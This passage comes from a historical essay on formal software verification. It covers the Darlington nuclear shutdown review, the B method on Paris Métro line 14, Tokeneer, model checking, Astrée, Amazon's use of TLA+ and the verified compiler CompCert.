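| OUT(o, c) | what the output devices may do for given outputs |
| REQ(m, c) | what the complete system is permitted to do |

The software is acceptable if it satisfies this condition:

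```
for all m, i, o and c:
IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c)  implies  REQ(m, c)
```

In words, take any true history m, and suppose the sensors could report it as i, the software could produce o from i, and the output devices could turn o into c. If nature allows m and c to occur together, the requirements must permit c as a response to m. The programmers control only SOF. The other relations come from the requirements and from engineers who know the plant and its devices.

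These are relations rather than functions because real devices are inexact. Suppose the trip table applies to the true value and the sensor may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. A true value of 110.5 may then arrive as 109.5. Software that follows the table exactly leaves the signal off when it should be on, so it fails the condition. Lowering the software's threshold to 109 fixes this, but a true value of 108.5 may also arrive as 109.5, and the signal then comes on when it should have stayed as it was. No software can meet the requirement as written, so REQ has to include a tolerance, for example by permitting either response between 108 and 110.

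Engineers can also check the requirements before any software exists. REQ must cover every history that NAT allows, which is the same completeness check applied to the whole system. For each such history, at least one response that REQ permits must also be physically possible.

The condition is an implication, so if any part of its left-hand side is false, the software may do anything. Parnas and Madey intended this for broken devices, since nobody can expect normal service from a program whose sensor has failed. To require reduced service in such cases, they add a second version of the condition, with weaker descriptions of the device and a weaker REQ. The same feature is dangerous if NAT is wrong, because the specification then allows behavior it should rule out. If NAT wrongly includes the assumption that the pressure never exceeds 150, a program that cancels the trip signal at 151 satisfies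 the condition.

### The Darlington shutdown review

The method's hardest trial was at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, which had two independent systems solely for shutting a reactor down in an emergency. For the first time in Canada, the shutdown decision depended entirely on software. One system had about 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other about 13,000 lines of Pascal. By 1987 the programmers had written and extensively tested the code, but many of the design documents did not exist, and the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, lacked confidence in the software.

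Kurt Asmis, whose division at the Board was responsible for accepting such software, later called software testing "purely anecdotal" in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, comparing it with the testing of a containment building. A building that withstands 1.15 times its design pressure in a test should also withstand every lower pressure, but programs lack this continuity. The Board also could not rely on installing spares, the usual remedy, because even separately written programs tend to go wrong in the same places, and it had no way to measure the software's reliability. It was used to seeing accidents and the defences against them described in equations, and it decided to ask for the same kind of description of the software.

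Ontario Hydro, the utility that owned the station, had already had the software checked by another method, which the Board judged inadequate. On the advice of Parnas, whom the Board had hired, the review then went as follows for each system:

1. One team wrote tables of the required behaviour, using the existing documents and the knowledge of shutdown specialists.
2. A second team wrote a "program function table" for each subprogram in the code, showing its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
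3. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets and analysed every mathematical difference to see whether it changed the behaviour.
4. The utility and the reactor's manufacturer presented the results to the Board at a walkthrough, with an independent consultant as moderator.

The second step does most to make code comparable with requirements, because it eliminates the program's intermediate variables. Suppose a programmer had coded the trip signal like this:

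```
t := reading − 100;
if t ≤ 0 then trip := off
else if t > 10 then trip := on
```

Substituting reading − 100 for t gives a table in which the signal is off for readings up to 100, unchanged above 100 up to and including 110, and on above 110. This table differs from the requirements table at exactly 110, where the program leaves the signal unchanged but the requirement is "on". The analysts would then have to decide whether it matters that the trip comes one step late.

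They did almost all of this by hand. In *Parnas Tables*, a talk with the same title as Atlee's, Kelly recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year and passing Excel tables around a network of Macs. One of the more complex routines in the Fortran system computed average power from a set of detectors. It had 433 lines, but only 34 of them were executable. Its tables would have filled about 21 pages, and the complete set filled twenty-four two-inch binders.

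Atlee puts the effort at 35 person-years and reports that the teams found relatively few important discrepancies but gained confidence in the code. It is harder to establish whether any discrepancy mattered for safety. Kelly's slides list the claim that one coding error did affect safety under the heading "Misconceptions - Issues", but don't describe the error.

The sources also disagree about the cost. Kelly's estimate of $18 million comes from multiplying 60 by 60 by 52 by $100, presumably 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That would be considerably more work than 35 person-years, and later in the same talk he speaks of upwards of $30 million. Both sums were small compared with the cost of delay, so the utility agreed to the review, though "reluctantly". By Kelly's calculation, interest on the money borrowed to build the station came to about $1.8 million a day,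 so ten days of waiting cost as much as his lower estimate for the whole review. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) reports that the delay in obtaining approval was extremely costly.

Kelly concluded that the money had bought no increase in safety. If the review left the software much as it was, he was right that the reactor was no safer afterwards. But the Board had wanted evidence to base a decision on, and the review provided it. Nobody tried putting the same effort into further testing or a different kind of inspection, so the record does not show that tables were the cheapest way to get that evidence.

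By the definition used so far, the Darlington software was not verified, because no machine checked the comparison. The trusted base was also large. Kelly complains that the process ignored the system kernel, the compiler and the timing. Asmis accepts that the Board relied on the testing process to cover the tools that turned program text into executable code, because they had proved reliable in service. But people did read these documents and argue over them in front of the regulator, which is much closer to the social process that De Millo and his co-authors thought program proofs could never have.

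### Building the software again

The Board provisionally licensed the station in 1990 but allowed no changes to the shutdown software. Any change might have meant repeating the entire review, which bore out De Millo's objection about altered programs. The Board told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that it could be maintained.

The new version applied information hiding throughout. The engineers listed the changes they considered likely and confined each one to a single module. They specified many constants as ranges and verified the software for the whole range, so that someone could later change a value within it without redoing the mathematics. They also checked the work in smaller steps, first the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, whereas the original review had compared code with requirements in almost a single step. The first of the two redesigned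 systems had 84 monitored variables, 27 controlled variables and about 40,000 lines of code, including comments.

Wassyng and Lawford reproduce several of its tables. One of them deals with a pair of push-buttons by which operators request or cancel an alternative limit on neutron power:

| ON button | OFF button | Alternative limit |
|---|---|---|
| not pressed | not pressed | no change |
| not pressed | pressed | cancelled |
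| pressed | not pressed | requested |
| pressed | pressed | requested |

A prose specification might well have omitted the last row. According to the same paper, nuclear engineers accepted the tables more readily when the conditions read like ordinary English, such as "Low Power setpoint is cancelled". A separate table defined each phrase exactly.

For the new software, the regulator no longer inspected everything but examined in detail a part of the finished product that the developers could not predict. Wassyng and colleagues consider the redesigned process far more effective than the original and object that researchers often judge the whole approach by its expensive first use. Wassyng consulted for the utility from 1989 to 2002, so this is an insider's judgment. Still, a good part of the original cost clearly came from reconstructing documents after the code was finished. Even the regulator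 did not want to use the method everywhere. Asmis reports that the software controlling the reactor in normal operation never went through a formal inspection because the techniques were too intensive for it.

### Parnas's seventeen points and a reply from SPARK

Two decades after Darlington, industry had still not widely adopted formal methods. In *Really Rethinking 'Formal Methods'*, Parnas (2010) argued that the methods themselves were partly to blame and that researchers should question the assumptions behind them. The lecture slides *Formal Methods* summarise his case: industry uses whatever benefits it, and nobody would write papers about success stories if formal methods were in ordinary use. He suspected that many of the published successes needed heroic efforts or came simply from clever people scrutinising code.

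Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston had already met this last problem in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), when they looked at a software toolset that the English firm Praxis had partly specified in a formal notation. The product seemed less troublesome than usual, but they found it hard to say whether this was due to the notation, the style of programming or the talent of the staff. The same doubt applies to Darlington, where dozens of capable people studied about 20,000 lines of code for a year. Some of the confidence they gained must have come from the study and not from the tables.

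Parnas listed seventeen matters that needed rethinking. Yannick Moy, who worked on the SPARK programming language and its proof tools, took up thirteen of them in AdaCore's *Did SPARK 2014 Rethink Formal Methods?* (2016). He left out the other four because he thought they concerned choices of technology or terminology. The thirteen fall into four groups.

The first group concerns how to describe a program's state, including arrays, hidden data, side effects and the form of expressions. In mathematics a variable is a placeholder, but in a program it is a place where a value is stored, and one place can have two names. If i is 2, then a[i] and a[2] are the same element. Applied naively, Hoare's assignment rule could be used to prove that if a[2] is 0 before a[i] := 5, it is still 0 afterwards, because the text "a[i]" does not occur in "a[2] = 0". The usual repair is to treat the whole array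 as one variable. Moy replied that SPARK specifications are expressions in the programming language, so they can describe any data the program can, and that "abstract state" stands for hidden data. Parnas also wanted methods that treat side effects as normal. SPARK partly accommodates this by allowing them in procedures but not in functions, so that evaluating an expression never changes anything.

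A second group covers termination, nondeterminism and time. A reactor's shutdown program is supposed to run forever, so Parnas suggested treating endless programs as the normal case and terminating ones as special. SPARK does so, and its users prove termination separately where they want it. Parnas wanted to represent time as an ordinary variable, without special logic, much as in the four-variable model. Moy showed how to specify that an input has been zero for the past 5 seconds. If the program runs every 100 milliseconds, that period covers its last 50 runs, and the programmer can record them in extra variables that exist only for the proof. This method counts runs but does not prove that each one finishes within 100 milliseconds, which Moy conceded is hard to do from source code.

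Parnas wanted specifications to be statements about observable behaviour, and he wanted research on mathematical documentation. He also proposed replacing the separate precondition and postcondition with one relation between the starting and stopping states. In the division example, the relation could require that x stay the same, which would rule out the program that sets everything to zero. SPARK keeps the two conditions, but a postcondition can refer to a variable's old value, which removes the practical difference.

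The last group concerns how well the mathematics fits the machine and the engineer's purpose. Parnas objected to methods that ignore the finite size of numbers, which he called one of the most frequent causes of bugs. SPARK's proofs do cover overflow, which was the fault in Bloch's binary search, and its analysis works on a model derived from the program text. Parnas also thought that engineers need answers to specific questions more than a general verdict of "correct". They typically calculate quantities to choose between designs that would all work. Moy pointed to eight specific objectives that SPARK can serve, which are narrower than correctness. But a proof that a program has no run-time errors is still a verdict rather than a quantity, so it gives little help in choosing between two designs that both pass.

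Most of these answers are good individually, and Moy says that the article influenced some critical decisions in the design of SPARK 2014. He also admits that SPARK already had many of them in some form before the article appeared. That weakens Parnas's diagnosis, because missing features cannot be the whole explanation for slow adoption if the right features already existed. John Rushby of SRI International had offered a different explanation a few years earlier in *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream*, which attributes the new prospects for formal methods to techniques packaged inside tools that a wide variety of engineers can use. Parnas had taken a similar position in 1995, when he and Madey wrote that their documents would not be fully practical without new tools to do the dreariest work, check the tables and generate tests from them. The Naval Research Laboratory later developed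 such tools, and Bharadwaj (2003), in *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method*, recommended them for assessing the documents at each step of the 1986 process.

### Problems that tables leave unsolved

Tables were also used outside the Navy and the nuclear industry. Atlee lists Lockheed's C-130J transport aircraft and Medtronic's medical devices among the applications of Parnas's tables and related methods. But Parnas and Madey acknowledged that all their experience with the method, though successful, had shown it to be "very time consuming", and that some of its difficulties would remain even with better tools.

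A table can be complete and disjoint but still wrong. If somebody writes 120 instead of 110 throughout the trip table, the table passes both checks, and only a person who knows the reactor can catch the error. Readers may also misunderstand a correct table. Atlee shows two formats that look alike but follow different rules, and researchers had to define what each format meant before anyone could rely on it.

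Large systems need many tables, and checking each one separately does not show that they work together. Two tables may respond to the same variable, for instance, so a single event triggers both. Atlee's slides recommend reviewing such combinations, which includes searching for deadlocks and unreachable states. Wassyng and Lawford call it a crucial challenge to divide up the requirements without losing intellectual control of the whole.

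The method also depends on someone listing the right quantities. At Darlington, specialists in accident analysis could say which temperatures, pressures and power levels mattered, and reactor physics gave them reason to trust the list. If an important quantity is missing from m, checking the tables will not reveal the omission, because the quantity appears in none of them.

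## First industrial uses: railways, chips, aircraft and cloud designs

The first companies to use machine-checked proof regularly were more selective than Parnas, who wanted precise documents for every kind of software. Some applied it to systems with few rules that rarely change, such as train control. Others proved only that a program would never fail in one particular way, or checked only the design and tested the code as before.

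### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 without drivers, so software had to keep the trains apart. The manufacturer, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software using the B method. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised the method, and RATP, the public company that runs the Métro, supported it.

At Darlington, teams had reconstructed specifications for code that already existed. Developers using B start with the specification, an abstract model made up of variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. They replace this model in stages with more detailed ones, until the last is simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada. At each stage they have to prove that the new model refines the previous one.

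Suppose a program assigns platforms to trains arriving at a terminus. The abstract model keeps a set of free platforms and may choose any of them. The detailed model stores a flag for each platform and picks the lowest number:

```
abstract    choose any p in free; remove p from free
detailed    p := smallest i with flag[i] = 1; flag[p] := 0
link        i is in free exactly when flag[i] = 1
```

If at least one platform is free, the program chooses a platform p whose flag is 1. By the link, p is in the free set, so the abstract model allows the choice. Afterwards p has left the set and its flag is 0, so the link still holds. If the programmer forgets to clear the flag, the link no longer holds, because flag[p] is still 1 although p is no longer free. The proof then fails, and the programmer finds the fault before the program sends two trains to one platform.

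The developers of line 14 wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which yielded 86,000 lines of Ada, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, gives the number of proof obligations as 27,800. Tools proved about 92% of them automatically. People guided the proofs of the other 8.1%, roughly 2,250 obligations, in 7.1 person-months. They completed about fifteen per working day, so most of these proofs must have been short. The 7.1 person-months do not include the time spent writing the models. On the same list, Mentre (2014) wrote in *Scalability of Formal Methods* that such projects left no obligations unproved.

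*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* also reports that nobody detected a bug after the proofs, in later tests or in operation. That claim appears on the website of the company that sells the B tool, so it isn't independent. The same company's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP official who called the software "almost perfect the first time". This is a little weaker, and he said it in April 1998, before the line opened.

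Even taken as reported, the result covers only the safety-critical functions, and it relies on the translator, the compiler and the hardware being correct. Train control also suits the method unusually well, because the track is fixed, RATP knew from long experience how trains should run on it, and no attacker was trying to violate the assumptions.

### Tokeneer

The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned Praxis, the English firm then behind SPARK, to rebuild part of Tokeneer so that it could measure what this kind of development cost. Tokeneer controls the door to a secure area. The program reads a visitor's smart card, compares the visitor's fingerprint with the data on the card and unlocks the door if everything matches.

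Praxis wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on set theory, and refined it into a more detailed design. It then wrote the core of the program in SPARK. It proved that the core had no run-time errors and had some of the required security properties, but it did not prove functional correctness.

*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on the project. They wrote 9,939 lines of core code in SPARK and 3,697 lines of support software in ordinary Ada. While coding, they wrote 203 lines a day in SPARK and 182 in Ada. Over the whole project, however, they averaged 38 lines a day for the core and 88 for the support software, because the core also needed a specification, a formal design and proofs.

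*A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) points out that repetitive code, such as the 17 nearly identical lines that set up the names of the program's 17 log files, inflates the productivity figure in lines per day.

Independent testers simulated a year of use and found no defects in the core, only two omissions from the user manual. Outsiders could examine the whole project from 2008, and by 2011 they had found five defects in the core. Two were harmless in the code as it stood, and the other three were potential security holes. Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, explains that the newest tools at their strictest setting would have caught one of the three, and that Praxis would have found another if it had proved the remaining security properties. Closer study of the test coverage could also have exposed the third.

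Five defects in almost 10,000 lines is still low. The comparison with the support software is more informative, because the outsiders found the most significant errors in that software. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston had wondered whether an earlier Praxis success was due to the method or to the talent of the staff. Here the same engineers wrote both parts, so talent can't explain the difference, though the parts' different jobs might.

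AdaCore later moved the program to a newer version of SPARK. In *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014*, Moy reports cutting the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39. Despite the paper's title, he and his colleagues justified the remaining 39 by hand. Most of these arose because the tool had no information that certain pieces of text are short.

### Searching all the states

Chip designers took up a different method, model checking. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented it independently in the early 1980s. It suits circuits because a circuit has a fixed number of storage bits and therefore a finite number of states.

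The number of possible states is finite but very large. Each yes/no variable doubles it, so n variables give 2ⁿ states. Ten variables give 1,024, and thirty give about a billion. Three hundred, a small number for a chip, give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system may never reach most of these states, but the early model checkers listed states one at a time and could handle only about 100,000.

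Symbolic model checking describes whole sets of states with formulas. In a system of 300 variables, the formula "x₁ is true" covers half of all the states without listing any. The checker begins with a formula for the starting states and works out a formula for the states reachable in one more step. It adds these states to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. Then it looks for a state in the set that violates the property. In 1986, Randal Bryant had published the binary decision diagram, a compact way to store such formulas. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*, a 1990 paper by Jerry Burch, Clarke and others, described the method.

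That many states correspond to only about 67 variables. Later tools handled many more, though the limit depends on the circuit. The diagrams stay small when the set of states has a regular structure, but Bryant showed that for multiplication they grow exponentially whatever the order of the variables. In 1992 Clarke and his students checked a design from the Futurebus+ standard for keeping several processors' copies of the same data consistent, and found errors that its reviewers had missed.

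### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor was getting some divisions wrong. For example, the chip gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium divided in base 4, choosing each digit of the quotient from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 by looking it up in a table. Before each choice, the remainder had to be between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. If it is 2.6 times the divisor, the correct digit is 2, which leaves 0.6. Multiplying this by 4 for the next digit gives 2.4, which is still within the limits. Five table entries near the upper limit wrongly held 0. With a 0, the remainder stays at 2.6 and becomes 10.4 at the next digit, which is too large for any later digits to correct.

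The limit is an invariant, like x = q·y + r in division by repeated subtraction, and proving it requires examining every entry in the table. Tests missed the fault because very few divisions use the bad entries. Intel estimated about one in nine billion for random numbers.

Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, Intel offered everyone a replacement and set aside $475 million for the cost. Unlike a software company, which can send out a corrected program, Intel could not correct the table in chips it had already sold. Its managers could now compare the cost of proof with that $475 million.

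Bryant soon showed that binary decision diagrams could have found the bad entries by checking a single step of the division, although a complete divider was too large for them. At Intel's rival AMD, Tom Lynch worked with J Moore and Matt Kaufmann on a machine-checked proof of the division algorithm in the K5 processor. Intel had done some formal verification before 1994, and it expanded the work, especially on arithmetic. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had made formal verification the main method of checking the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions, and had dropped coverage-driven testing for that part. The work took about twenty person-years.

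Intel's engineers also used TLA+, a language created by Lamport, who had defended verification in 1979, to check designs before anyone had described the circuits in detail. According to *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on Lamport's website, only one fault in the processor's internal design reached silicon in the areas they checked. They missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the logic in question would never interact with certain protocols.

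### Proving that one thing never happens

Airbus had a harder problem, because its flight-control programs were already large and had no formal specifications. Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE* recounts that the company could neither hire highly educated experts to write proofs nor investigate many false alarms. Mauborgne belonged to the group at the École normale supérieure in Paris that developed Astrée, a program that analyses C code automatically. The group chose to check that a program never divides by zero, overflows a number or makes any similar run-time error, because this property needs no separate specification. Such an error caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, within a minute of launch, when its software tried to fit too large a number into 16 bits.

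For each point in a program, Astrée calculates a set that includes every value a variable could have there. If no value in the set causes an error, the program is safe at that point. But the set may also include values that never occur, and these can trigger false alarms. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and the program sets y to x − x, which is always 0. An analyser that tracks only ranges subtracts one range from the other and gets a range of −10 to 10 for y. It then reports that 100/(y + 5) may divide by zero. To avoid this, the analyser has to record that both ranges belong to the same x. The group built similar information into Astrée about calculations common in flight software, such as digital filters.

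ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that Astrée first reached zero false alarms on the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340. Cousot (2007) puts the first version of that software at 130,000 lines and the A380's at a million. Astrée analysed the A380 code in 14 hours with no false alarms, according to an account published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (IEEE CSS, 2019).

These results took some work. Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the tool at first produces a small number of false alarms, which engineers must reduce to zero by tuning it. In *INS*, the French research funding agency ANR attributes the result to Astrée's specialisation in one kind of error in one kind of program. Astrée had to be extended to handle software that runs several tasks at once, as Miné and Delmas describe.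 A program without run-time errors can still behave incorrectly, for example by moving the wrong control surface.

Microsoft used the same strategy on device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers, disks and other hardware. Other companies write most of them, but a faulty one can crash the whole computer. Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research built a tool called SLAM, which checks whether a driver obeys the operating system's rules. One rule forbids a driver to release a lock that it doesn't hold. Microsoft had to write each rule only once for thousands of drivers.

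Suppose a driver acquires a lock if n > 0 and later, with n unchanged, releases it if n > 0. SLAM first replaces the driver with a simplified program that has a single yes/no variable for whether the driver holds the lock. A model checker searches this program and finds a path that breaks the rule by releasing the lock without acquiring it. SLAM then checks whether the real driver could follow that path and finds that it couldn't, because n > 0 can't be false at the first test and true at the second. SLAM therefore adds a yes/no variable for n > 0 to the simplified program, and the next search no longer finds that path.

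The process can run out of time, so false alarms remain. Ball and colleagues reported in *SLAM2* (2010) that a new version had cut the false alarm rate from 25.7% to under 4% for one class of drivers. The rate was under 0.05% for drivers written to a newer interface. Microsoft could then make the check compulsory for Windows 7 drivers.

### Amazon's designs

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, began using formal specification in 2011. They had found that the worst faults in their systems were often in the design. The code did what the programmers intended, but the design failed under some rare combination of crashes and delays.

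Tim Rath had designed the way DynamoDB, a database, copies data between data centres. He had tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs, which found several faults. He then learned TLA+ and described the design in it, all within a couple of weeks. A model checker running on ten machines found a further fault that could lose customers' data. The shortest sequence of events that exposed it had 35 steps, and it had escaped design reviews, code reviews and testing. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list results for several systems:

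| System | Lines of specification | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage, network algorithm | 804 | 2, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 storage, moving data | 645 | 1, and another in the first proposed repair |
| DynamoDB, replication | 939 | 3 |
| EBS, managing disk volumes | 102 | 3 |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | none, but missed one |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | 1 |

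In the missed fault, the system failed to do something it should eventually have done. The engineers had checked only that the system never did anything wrong, so their specification was too weak to reveal the fault.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers at every level had learned it and got useful results in two to three weeks, some in their spare time. These early users may have been unusually keen, though. A later Amazon article, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, reports that many engineers outside the first teams struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon therefore also adopted P, a language for describing designs as groups of machines that exchange messages.

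According to the 2015 article, engineers usually asked how anyone could know that the code matched the checked design, and the answer was "we do not know." Programmers wrote the code by hand, and Amazon turned to proofs about some of its actual programs only later. The model checker also explored systems of limited size, so its results were not proofs for every number of servers. It did not predict overloads in which slow responses make customers' programs repeat their requests and slow the system further, because such an overload does not violate the logic of the design.

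### Hoare's question

In March 1996, Hoare returned to his 1969 forecast that proof would eventually be worthwhile. By then software controlled a great deal of the world, and almost none of it had been proved correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he tried to explain why it was reliable anyway. A 2020 blog post with the same title quotes him as saying that, twenty years before the paper, it had been reasonable to predict that unreliable programs would severely limit the size of software. AcaWiki's summary of the paper gives his rough figure of one to ten errors per thousand lines of professional code. Yet software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers.

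Hoare answered that programmers had relied on the same methods as other engineers. They managed inspections and reviews strictly, tested for many kinds of fault and removed errors from products already in use. They also wrote programs defensively, with extra checks to limit the damage when something went wrong. Hoare gave proof only a "small direct role" in large programs, but thought that research on it had supplied the concepts behind the best current practice. In a later example, programs written by Amazon's engineers contain assertions like Turing's, but the computer tests them while the service is running.

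Hoare's explanation fits software with many users, who can report faults and live with most of them in the meantime. It is less reassuring about a program's first use in new conditions. The code that failed on Ariane 5, less than three months after Hoare's talk, had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large number.

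## A verified compiler and a verified kernel, 2005 to 2014

The proofs for line 14 and Tokeneer covered the program text but left the compiler in the trusted base. If a proved program runs on an operating system, the operating system is in the trusted base too. Between 2005 and 2014, Xavier Leroy's group at INRIA, a French computing research institute, built a C compiler called CompCert. In the same period, a group at the Australian research centre NICTA built an operating-system kernel called seL4. Both groups proved functional correctness, which had previously seemed practical only for much smaller programs.

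### What CompCert's theorem promises

Compilers sometimes silently produce a wrong program from a correct one. According to Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), makers of safety-critical software had dealt with this by testing more, switching optimisations off and, in extreme cases, reading the generated instructions by hand. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. He wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and proved it correct there.

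A specification for a compiler has to say when two programs do the same thing. Leroy compares their behaviours, meaning what an outside observer could record. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and how the run turns out. The program may stop, run for ever or "go wrong", which means that it attempts something the language gives no meaning to, such as dividing by zero. For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem is:

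```
if    the compiler accepts S and produces C,
and   S can behave as B, where B is not "going wrong",
then  C can behave as B
```

Users need a slightly different guarantee, that the compiled code does nothing the source forbids. The theorem alone does not rule out C doing B on some runs and something else on others. Leroy therefore proves separately that the compiled code is deterministic, so that it has only one behaviour in a given environment. If S cannot go wrong, it has some behaviour B, and by the theorem C has B too. Since B is then C's only behaviour, C does nothing the source forbids. This is easier than a direct proof because the argument can follow the source program one step at a time.

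The theorem makes an exception for programs that go wrong so that the compiler can optimise. If a program never uses the result of a division, a good compiler deletes the division. When the divisor is zero, the source program goes wrong but the compiled one doesn't. This is harmless, but without the exception it would violate the theorem. Because of the exception, CompCert guarantees nothing about a source program that can go wrong, so somebody has to rule that out by other means, for example with an analyser like Astrée. After that, anything they prove about the behaviour of the source also holds for the compiled code.

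The specification is weak in that a compiler that rejects every program satisfies it, as Leroy points out. He leaves it to ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. The theorem also sets no minimum speed for the compiled code.

### One small pass

The part of CompCert that Leroy describes translates a program through six intermediate languages, each a little closer to machine instructions. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and if every pass does, so does the whole chain.

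To prove a pass correct, Leroy defines a relation between the states of the old program and those of the new one. He shows that the two programs start in related states, and that whenever the old program takes a step, the new one can reach a related state with the same inputs and outputs. He calls this a simulation.

One of the smallest passes is branch tunnelling. Earlier passes leave behind instructions that only send control somewhere else, and this pass redirects each jump to its final destination:

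```
before                                after
1: x := x + 1; go to 2                1: x := x + 1; go to 4
2: go to 3                            2: go to 4   (never reached)
3: go to 4                            3: go to 4   (never reached)
4: if x < 10 go to 1 else go to 5     4: if x < 10 go to 1 else go to 5
```

The final destination of points 2, 3 and 4 is point 4. The relation requires that when the old program is at some point, the new one is at that point's final destination, with the same values in all its variables. One trip round the loop looks like this:

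| Old program moves | New program moves | Idle jumps still ahead of the old program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | stays at 4 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | stays at 4 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 0 |

The last column is needed because the new program sometimes takes no step when the old one does. If this could go on forever, the relation might match an old program that keeps running with a new one that has stopped. The proof therefore needs a quantity that falls each time the new program takes no step, much like a loop variant. Here that quantity is the number of idle jumps ahead.

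The same argument shows that a compiler can get stuck following jumps. If instruction 6 is "go to 7" and instruction 7 is "go to 6", a compiler that follows the jumps to find their destination will never finish. Leroy's simple solution is to limit how many jumps the compiler follows. An anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested a neater one, which records the jumps one at a time and leaves out any that would close a circle. The two instructions then become one that jumps to itself, and the compiled program runs for ever, as it should. Leroy found that many such translations, which books on compilers treat as obvious, were "surprisingly tricky" to prove correct.

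For some of the harder tasks in CompCert, Leroy didn't prove the algorithm itself but proved correct a checker for its output. A compiler has to fit a program's variables into a limited number of processor registers, for example, and two variables can't share a register while the program still needs both values. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, but checking one only requires going through the conflicting pairs. CompCert therefore leaves the search to unproved code and passes the result to the proved checker. If the checker finds a mistake, the compiler reports an error and produces no code.

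### What Csmith found

At first the proof didn't cover the parser, the code that simplified the C program before the first proved pass, or the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a file the machine can run. Coq had to translate Leroy's definitions into the language Caml before anyone could run them, so CompCert also depended on that translation and on the Caml compiler. CompCert's model of memory assumed that memory never runs out.

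A group at the University of Utah tested CompCert along with ten other compilers or families of compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's tool, Csmith, a 40,000-line program that writes random C programs. Each generated program must have a single correct result. This is hard to ensure because the C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning and 52 in which the compiler may choose between several meanings. Csmith has to avoid these situations or, where the compiler has a choice, make sure it doesn't affect the result. Each generated program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The group compiled the program with several compilers and suspected a compiler if its version printed a different number from the rest.

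Shared faults, which had worried the regulator at Darlington, were less of a problem in these compiler tests. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer, though they would have missed an error that all the compilers shared.

In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers judged 25 of the GCC faults serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. Programmers traditionally switch off optimisation as a precaution, but 4 of the GCC faults and 19 of the LLVM faults appeared even with it off.

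CompCert was not exempt. It compiled the following expression so that the answer was 0, meaning false:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1, for true. This fault and five like it were in the unproved code that simplified the C program. Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of that code.

Two further faults involved an instruction that holds a 16-bit number, which can go no lower than −32,768. CompCert put −44,432 there. Its formal description of the PowerPC omitted the limit, so the proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one. Cohn had warned about this kind of gap in connection with VIPER. It did no harm here because the assembler rejected such numbers, as CompCert's developers had expected.

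Yang and colleagues found many faults in the optimising passes of other compilers, but none in CompCert's that made it produce wrong code. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could no longer find a silent error.

The totals for different compilers are not directly comparable. Most of the testing went into GCC and LLVM, and CompCert optimised only lightly, which gave it fewer chances to go wrong. Light optimisation can't fully explain CompCert's better result, though, because GCC and LLVM had faults even with optimisation off. Csmith also didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions at the time, so CompCert's handling of them went untested. The study still supplies some of the objective evidence that De Millo and his co-authors had asked for, because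 outsiders set out to break a proved program, and the wrong code they found came from the part without a proof or from a mistaken description of the machine.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

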